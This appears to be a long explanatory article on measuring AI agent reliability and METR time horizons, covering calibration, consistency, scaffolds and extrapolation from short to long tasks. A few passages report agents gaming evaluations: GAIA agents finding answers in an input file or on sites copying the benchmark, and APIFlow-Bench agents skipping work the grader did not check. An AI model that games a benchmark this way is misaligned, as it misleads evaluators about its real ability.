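Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated. An agent that solves a task and says so appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five casual versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Other runs changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM, or renamed the fields in database responses. GPT-4o also checked the run records for rule violations.

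High scores for fault robustness are weak evidence that agents recover well, because few of the simulated faults would reach the agent. In the tool-fault test, the software triggered a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, in 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. A fault would reach the agent only if all three retries failed, which happens in $0.7\times0.5\times0.3$, or 10.5%, of cases. That is about 2% of all tool calls, so an agent that makes ten calls would have a 19% chance of seeing any fault.

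Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results and includes two corrections made since the first draft of the paper. The original formula for outcome consistency scored a task zero unless all its runs agreed, so early figures of 30% to 75% were too low. Agents could also find GAIA answers in an input file or on websites that copy the benchmark, until the researchers blocked both. The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and it has no results for current leaders such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

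### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

The apparent size of the reliability gains depends partly on the scale. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Between the two, accuracy closed 70% of the gap to a perfect score and reliability closed 58%, which is not a dramatic difference. However, more than three quarters of the rise in reliability comes from the Brier score, which improves when accuracy alone improves. Consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. The conclusion that the gains are small therefore holds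 for consistency, but robustness scores started so high that the tests could hardly have detected progress.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, had the lowest discrimination of all 15, at 0.57. The three most accurate agents on GAIA had Brier scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.73. They would have done better, scoring 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80, if they had reported their own average success rate as their confidence on every question.

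The agents differed more in how well they handled casual wording than in how well they handled technical faults. On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, 13 of the 15 agents score at least 0.92 for fault robustness, while prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. Casual wording reduced performance more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas on an open question a misreading can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

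Agents also chose similar types of action from run to run but varied their order. Scores for the mix of actions range from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for the order range from 0.58 to 0.78. The measures themselves produce part of this gap, because two runs with the same order must have the same mix, but two runs with the same mix can differ in order. The researchers interpret the gap as a sign of unstable planning.

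Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. On GAIA, the result is also partly due to how the metric is calculated, because an agent that rarely succeeds has little room to vary. The agent with 12.9% accuracy has the same outcome consistency, 0.84, as three agents with accuracies between 68% and 80%. But its results varied between runs by about 45% of the maximum possible at its accuracy, compared with 23% to 30% for the other three, which makes it the least consistent of the four by that standard.

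This explanation doesn't work everywhere. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 32.1% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.69, and another with 80.8% accuracy and a consistency of 0.65. The less accurate agent has no built-in advantage in this case. But with only 26 tasks, each consistency score has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the 0.04 difference could easily be due to chance.

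### Whether capable agents become reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue in their appendix that reliability needs its own measure unless accuracy is perfect, which current agents don't achieve on realistic tasks. They are replying to people who see no need for a separate measure because an agent that never fails is also consistent and can safely claim certainty. For unsupervised work with high stakes, they put the accuracy at which reliability stops being a separate concern at 99.9% to 99.999%.

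The objection is stronger for outcome consistency than this reply suggests. An agent with 95% accuracy has an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, and GPT-6.2 Astra already gives nearly the same results every time on the easy prompts of Humanity's First Exam. High accuracy does not guarantee a minimum level of discrimination, however, because an agent that fails one task in a hundred may be just as confident on that task as on the others.

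In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five more times each on CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of published papers from the original code and data. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, which limits their calibration score to about 0.39. None of them distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. Five agents are a small sample, but the result suggests that more accurate agents are more consistent but not necessarily better at judging their own work.

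Reliability may also be improving fast enough, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues concede that if the trend in their first draft continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their data can't settle the question, since no agent on the tracker is near those levels of reliability.

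### Two benchmarks and one scaffold each

The paper also acknowledges that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that each model ran in only one scaffold per benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues show how much the scaffold can matter. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the CORE-Bench tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, but 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, where it solved all the tasks, than in Anthropic's own Claude Code, where it solved 92.3%. A company that compared the two models only in CORE-Agent would have rejected GPT-5.4 because it worked poorly with that scaffold.

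The choice of benchmark can reverse a finding about agents' confidence. Most agents were overconfident on τ-bench, while the agents on CORE-Bench were far too cautious. An evaluator therefore needs to measure an agent's calibration on the task in question before applying a fixed adjustment, such as subtracting 20 points from its reported confidence.

### The reliability score is an average too

There are the same reasons to distrust a single reliability score as a single capability score. On GAIA, three agents have the same overall reliability of 0.82 but accuracies of 25.7%, 54.7% and 76.2%. All three also score 0.94 for robustness and between 0.76 and 0.80 for consistency, so even these separate dimensions barely distinguish them.

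Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice and advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their purpose. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further by dropping the combined score and requiring evaluators to set a minimum for each metric before the test begins. An agent's steady costs then can't make up for poor compliance, and nobody can change the minimums after seeing the results.

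*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps all four dimensions but adds two for agents that change outside systems or store memories: recoverability, which includes how long it takes to detect and undo a failure, and governability. Recoverability matters a great deal for refunds, because a wrong payment that staff can reverse within an hour is a smaller problem than one that nobody notices for a month. Both errors get the same scores on the twelve metrics unless the judge rates their severity differently.

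### One success in 15 research projects

Longer, more open-ended tasks produce larger differences between runs. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-winning machine-learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked agents to invent a method that beat the older ones. An agent using GPT-5 attempted each project three times, with up to 12 hours and $10 per run. It beat the best older method in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

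The successful run involved explaining predictions about time series. It scored 0.589 on one of the project's two main measures, above the published method's 0.463, but the three runs averaged 0.329. On the other measure, the successful run scored 0.525, below even the older method's 0.573. Across all five projects, the agent's best run reached 76% of the published result on average, and its typical run reached 39%.

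Garikaparthi and colleagues describe this as a gap between capability and reliability. That fits the large spread between runs, but on four of the five projects, even the best run did not beat the older method overall. In one of these, which involved training simulated robots, the best run scored 1,407 and the older method 3,395. On these four projects the agent lacked the ability, at least within the limits of the test, so greater consistency alone would not have helped.

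The researchers also tested possible remedies. Giving the agent another 12 hours and $10 brought no improvement. Telling it the main idea of the published method did not help it beat the older methods, so its main problem was carrying out ideas rather than finding them. A tool for running experiments in parallel made results worse. In one case the agent started three jobs, mistook their empty logs for a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

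### Where scaffolds help engineering code

A scaffold that lets a model run and correct its code can help the model solve new tasks or make it more reliable on tasks it already solves sometimes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, a November 2026 study, separates the two effects. Its 17 tasks involve the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. Six models each wrote every program five times in a single pass, without running it, and then five times in each of two scaffolds, giving 102 combinations of model and task per scaffold.

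| Change from single pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Solved for the first time | 10 | 9 |
| Solved more often than before | 31 | 22 |
| Solved less often than before | 11 | 13 |
| No longer solved | 1 | 5 |

Most of the gains were on tasks that the model had already solved at least once. With only five runs per task, some of these changes are due to chance. A model with a 20% success probability fails five times in a row 33% of the time, so a task can appear newly solved even if nothing has changed. If the scaffolds had no effect, rises and falls in success rate should be about equally common. SimpleAgent produced 41 rises and 12 falls, which is clear evidence of a benefit. The evidence for OpenHands is weaker, with 31 rises and 18 falls. OpenHands also ran out of tokens or time in 83 of its 510 runs, compared with nine for SimpleAgent.

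A scaffold can also make an agent more likely to succeed at least once in several runs without making it more likely to succeed in all of them. With SimpleAgent, GPT-5.6 Luna's chance of at least one success in three runs rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its chance of succeeding in all three stayed at about 38%.

The higher ceiling helps only someone who can recognise a correct program, and the agents were poor at that. The researchers used language models as judges to examine 249 failed submissions. In 73% of them, the agent's own tests left out relevant cases, for instance by checking a solver only on a perfect cube when it also had to handle distorted shapes. In 28.5%, the program and its tests contained the same mistake. For example, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the wrong reading in both, so its tests passed.

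The researchers therefore had a second agent do the testing. It could run the program but not read its source code. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, the chance of three successes in three runs reached 88.8%, compared with 68.8% and 79.4% for the two models in a single pass. Some of this gain may come from being able to run code, because neither model worked alone in either scaffold. Six of the 85 programs that passed the second agent's tests were still wrong.

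## Predicting success from task length

A company that has tested an agent on one-hour programming jobs may want to know how the agent would do on four-hour ones. METR's time horizons offer an estimate, because they relate an agent's success rate to human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

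### From human times to a time horizon

The original test had 170 tasks. The 66 shortest consist of a single step that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and working out from samples how to convert data to a new format takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven are research problems in machine learning, which METR rates at eight hours each.

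METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed more than 800 of their attempts at the tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the human time is one hour. METR's researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no usable timed attempts.

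Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, a run counted as a success if it reached a threshold that represents human performance.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the predicted success rate on tasks with human time $t$, and METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to best fit the curve to the agent's results. Tasks from larger families get less weight. For instance, each task in a family of four gets half the weight of a task that is the only one in its family.

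When $t=h$, the formula gives 1/2 for any $\beta$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the human time multiplies the odds of failure (failures per success) by $2^{\beta}$.

To find the horizon $t_p$ for another success rate $p$, we set $S(t_p)=p$ and solve for $t_p$:

$$(t_p/h)^{\beta}=\frac{1}{p}-1,\qquad t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

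At $p=80\%$, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is $4^{-1/\beta}$. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.8, the ratio is $4^{-1.25}$, or 0.177, and the 80% horizon is about 21 minutes.

| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 93% |
| 21 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
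| 8 hours | 25% |

If its jobs resembled METR's tasks, the company could expect this agent to complete 64% of one-hour jobs, 36% of four-hour jobs and 25% of eight-hour jobs. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent fails at every longer job.

### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average (95% interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and were four to six times shorter, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. If the trend continued, the 50% horizon would pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

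The researchers trusted the trend more than any single horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in difficulty for models, so a test that happens to include tasks that are easy for models raises every model's measured horizon but leaves the growth rate largely unchanged.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the test to 228 tasks and changed several estimates considerably.

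| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changes mainly to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimated growth rate therefore also depends on the choice of tasks, though less than the individual horizons do. The new test has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human timings for only five of them and estimated how long the others take.

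*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), a note for METR, explains a statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. The fitting program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. When an agent solves most of the test tasks, few results show where its success rate drops to 50%, and a shallower curve puts that point at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

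By 2026, the leading models were approaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task. When METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

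METR published a new version of the measure on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continues. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

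These numbers allow a rough check on forecasts made from the trend. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so growth was near the top of Cotra's range and well above the long-run trend, although the tasks have changed since the forecast.

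*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to METR's results from before this update. All four matched about equally well, so the data could not show how growth would continue. The steady exponential curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and an accelerating curve reached it in November 2027. A curve that levels off almost never reached one month.

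### How much the analysis affects the result

Better results on easy tasks can lower an agent's 50% horizon. When Barry counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. METR's formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few real ones flatten the whole curve, which then drops below 80% sooner but reaches 50% later.

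Barry also tried other curves, including one from survival analysis. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR's own formula with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. This suggests that each model's results contain too little information to estimate a separate slope well, which matters for 80% horizons because they depend on the slope.

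A few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve does. When Barry removed the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the total, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, nearly all because the removed tasks included a few machine-learning research tasks on which it had done well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry considers the results legitimate.

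The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks most, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry cannot rule out a reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

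Other corrections would raise the horizons. METR leaves out people who fail a task, although many of them would have needed longer than those who succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as two people's times usually differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

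An evaluator can therefore rely on a time horizon's order of magnitude and on the finding that horizons are growing rapidly, but not on a 20% difference between two models. Kwa makes the same point in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR. At the time, METR's published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

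### What a horizon does not mean

An agent's time horizon measures task difficulty by how long the task takes a person. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

The company also can't read the 50% as its chance of success on a particular two-hour task. An agent always solves some tasks of that length and never solves others, as GPT-5's repeated runs showed. The 50% is an average over METR's tasks, and a company that knows only the length of its job can't tell which kind of task it has.

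The human time is how long a task takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same issues. The agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. A repair that takes an experienced maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of 1 hour 40 minutes to 6 hours on METR's scale. A manager who used the maintainer's time would greatly overestimate the agent's chance of success.

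METR also excludes work that divides into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. In a genuinely long task, such as debugging a complex system, each step depends on what earlier steps revealed.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a person's job. Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and horizons outside software can be very different. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, even within technical work, 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times those Google reports for its own.

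Kwa adds that a company can't delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. The agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take staff longer to fix.

### Equal multiples of the horizon are unequal gains

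METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. The two rises represent equal gains in ability only if each tenfold increase in human time makes tasks harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 by replacing METR's straight line with a flexible curve:

$$\log\frac{S_j(t)}{1-S_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t).$$

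Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, and $f$ converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for models. In METR's method, $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian require only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. They also fitted a fuller version in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and related tasks tend to be hard or easy together.

The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. So on average, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for a model than tasks that take 2 minutes. On all 12 measures, both versions predicted results on families left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did, though many of the differences were small relative to their uncertainty.

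When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement can greatly increase the horizon. Suppose an old model solves 49% of two-minute tasks and 45% of half-hour tasks, while a new one solves 55% and 51%. The new model is six percentage points better at each length, but its 50% horizon is more than fifteen times as long, at just over 30 minutes compared with just under two.

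Nguyen and Fithian recommend two checks for any measure of this kind. The first is predictiveness, meaning whether human time predicts how hard a task is for models. Where it doesn't, as with tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, a longer horizon may reflect very little additional success. The second is comparability, meaning whether multiplying human time by the same factor adds the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. Human time predicts difficulty well over METR's whole range, so the test does well on the first check overall, but it does not pass the second.

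In these checks, Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate, and other critics dispute both. Nguyen and Fithian also suggest showing progress more directly by plotting each model's success rate at fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. A buyer who knows how long their tasks take would find such a chart more useful than a horizon.

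The flat stretch matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the straight line and the flexible curves nearly coincide. But those models' horizons were within the range of METR's old tasks, none of which took longer than 30 hours. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for longer tasks, and there may be other flat or steep stretches among tasks that take a week or a month.

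Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores $\alpha_j$, rescaled to METR's units, were almost identical to METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$). Their improved estimates of the horizon matched METR's less closely. METR's numbers may therefore work better as general ability scores than as task lengths.

### Estimating human time from model results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found a linear relation between a task's difficulty for language models and the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. The paper estimated each task's difficulty from the results of many language models, using item response theory, the family of statistical models behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared these estimates with METR's human times for the original 170 tasks. Human time was about 2.26 times as long for each additional unit of difficulty, and the linear fit explained 81% of the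 variation in the logarithm of human time.

BRIDGE estimates human times for tasks that nobody has timed. If models' results place a task three units above a typical one-hour task, the expected human time is $2.26^3$, or about 11.5 hours. Hiring people to attempt every new benchmark is slow and expensive, so this could save a lot of work. Liu and colleagues applied the method to leading models and estimate that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months.

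A straight line can fit well overall even if one stretch of the data is flat. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, almost 17 doublings in length, and the flat stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, covers only about four of them. Liu and colleagues fitted only a straight line, so their result does not contradict the flat stretch. Moss, using a related method, also found a straight line acceptable, but the tasks were much more scattered around it than expected.

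The scatter limits how accurately BRIDGE can estimate the length of a single task. If the task lengths in a collection have a standard deviation of a factor of 20, estimates from a line that explains 81% of the variation would typically be off by a factor of 3.7. Such estimates would distinguish a ten-minute job from a ten-hour one, but not a one-hour job from a three-hour one.

Liu and colleagues describe their doubling time as independent support for METR's trend. It is only partly independent, because they converted difficulty into hours using METR's human times. Any consistent error in those times would affect both estimates.

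### Typical tasks and random tasks

The 80% horizon seems the more useful number for a company, but it is also more disputed. Moss points out that it could mean either the length at which an agent solves a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time or the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 2 on typical tasks, so it solves a typical one-hour task 80% of the time. Suppose also that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A third of the one-hour tasks are as easy as a typical 15-minute task, a third are typical, and a third are as hard as a typical four-hour task. The agent solves these 98%, 80% and 20% of the time, or 66% on average. With the same spread of difficulty, its average success rate is 80% on tasks of about 32 minutes.

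At 50%, the two definitions agree in this example because the easy tasks raise the average as much as the hard ones lower it. At 80%, the agent solves the easy tasks nearly every time, so they can't raise the average enough to offset the hard ones. The gap grows quickly as tasks become more varied. If the easy and hard tasks differed from typical ones by a factor of 20 instead of four, the 80% horizon for random tasks would be about seven minutes.

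Moss used METR's data to estimate horizons for typical tasks and for randomly chosen ones, and found that they differed by a factor of roughly ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen ones, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR's method ignores differences between tasks of the same length, so its 80% horizons apply to typical tasks and are about ten times too long for randomly chosen ones.

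Kwa and Barry replied in comments on Moss's post that METR's estimates are already closer to the horizon for random tasks. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, including the unusually easy and hard ones. When tasks vary a lot in difficulty, success falls more gradually with length, so the fitted curve is shallower. Kwa also cited one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, for which Moss's horizons were around 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

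The example above supports their reply. The agent solves 50% of random two-hour tasks and 66% of random one-hour tasks. A curve of METR's form through these two points has a slope of 0.97 and an 80% horizon of about 29 minutes. This horizon is close to the correct 32 minutes for random tasks and far from the 60 minutes for typical ones.

Moss conceded that it was wrong to say that METR's method gives the horizon for typical tasks, but still held that the method does not clearly give the horizon for random tasks either, because finding that horizon requires explicitly averaging over differences in difficulty. This doubt has some basis, since if difficulty varied by a factor of 20 in the example, the same two-point fit would give an 80% horizon of 12 minutes instead of the correct seven.

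Barry built a separate statistical model that does the averaging. Its 80% horizons for leading models were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were ten times shorter. Barry calculated the horizons using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, and suggested that Moss's were so short because Moss had combined such tasks with others whose length METR had only estimated. If METR lists a ten-hour task as a one-hour task, models will fail it far more often than expected, and the analysis will treat the error as a real difference in difficulty.

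Given this exchange, Moss's tenfold correction is unlikely to be right, but METR's 80% horizons are still imprecise. Kwa calls them an afterthought and warns that they are not independent of the 50% horizons, since both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. If an agent improves on very hard tasks, the curve can become shallower, which can lower the agent's 80% horizon even though it hasn't become worse at anything. A company that needs 80% success on half-hour jobs should test the agent on its own half-hour jobs.

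### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

Many companies would rather know the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR's formula gives a length for any success rate, but at 99% the result depends almost entirely on the slope. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 99% horizon can be anywhere from a few seconds to a few minutes.

| Slope β | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
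| 0.6 | 12 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 0.8 | 21 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 1.0 | 30 minutes | 1 minute 13 seconds |
| 1.2 | 38 minutes | 2 minutes 36 seconds |

Doubling the slope from 0.6 to 1.2 makes the 80% horizon about three times longer and the 99% horizon about 46 times longer. The formula also fits worst at high success rates, because agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them.

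Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks than the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, which is also how many runs without a failure support a claim of 99% reliability. Covering lengths from one second to about 30 hours would take five bands, each spanning a tenfold range, for a total of 1,500 tasks. METR adds that many of these would have to be very short, and that short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably.

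To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need far fewer than 1% of its tasks to be faulty, because faulty tasks limit the score of even a perfect agent. If 2% were faulty, METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

METR expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so they grow at the same rate whenever the curve's slope stays roughly constant. The test also has too few tasks to show whether rare failures are disappearing equally fast.

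## Estimating success over long chains of steps

Long tasks are expensive to test, so an evaluator may want to test an agent on short ones and multiply the success rates. Suppose a long task has $n$ steps, all of which must go right, and the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. It then completes the task with probability $p^n$. For a 100-step task, this is about 37% if the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and about 90% if it does so 99.9% of the time.

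Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps $H$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 |
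| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it handle tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

### Corrected errors and unnecessary steps

The formula counts any error as failure of the whole task, although an error that the agent corrects in time does no harm. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and corrects nine out of ten of them, its chance of a lasting error is 0.1% per step, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and corrected none. It then completes 100 steps 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it corrected none of its original errors.

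Small models recover much less often than that. *ReflectPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to recover, first measured how often Qwen3-8B does so on two multi-turn tool-use benchmarks. A stronger model judged the runs and found errors in 79% of them on one benchmark and 96% on the other. The agent later corrected only 19% of its erroneous steps. At that recovery rate, an agent that errs on 1% of its steps would complete 100 steps 44% of the time.

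*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether multiplying success rates on individual subtasks predicts success on a chain of them. In its tasks, agents use simulated web services, for example to renew an expired login and then fetch a meter reading. The 19 models attempted the subtasks separately and in chains of up to 20. They succeeded on 93% of the separate subtasks. Multiplying each model's rates gave an average prediction of 41% for chains of 20, but the models completed 74%. These averages exclude two services on whose longest chain no model ever succeeded. For GPT-5.5, the prediction was 35% and the result 73%, even with those two services included.

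Part of this gap arises because the grader checks only the final result of a chain and the earlier steps on which that result depends. Successful runs of the 20-subtask chains typically made 14 tool calls, so the agents had found ways to skip much of the work. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual success rates were almost the same, at 84%. An evaluator who multiplies the success rates of individual steps therefore has to know which steps the long task actually requires, and can't determine this from a list of its parts.

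### Ord's half-life

The steps of a real task are hard to count, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human time instead. Ord's proposal was that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people live or machines last, has a name for the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far: the hazard. With a constant hazard, the success rate on tasks with human time $t$ is

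$$S(t)=2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so $h$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord judged that his one-parameter curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's two-parameter logistic curve. On Ord's curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, fairly close to the ratio of 0.25 that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

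In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted the Weibull curve, which adds a number $k$ for the way the hazard changes:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

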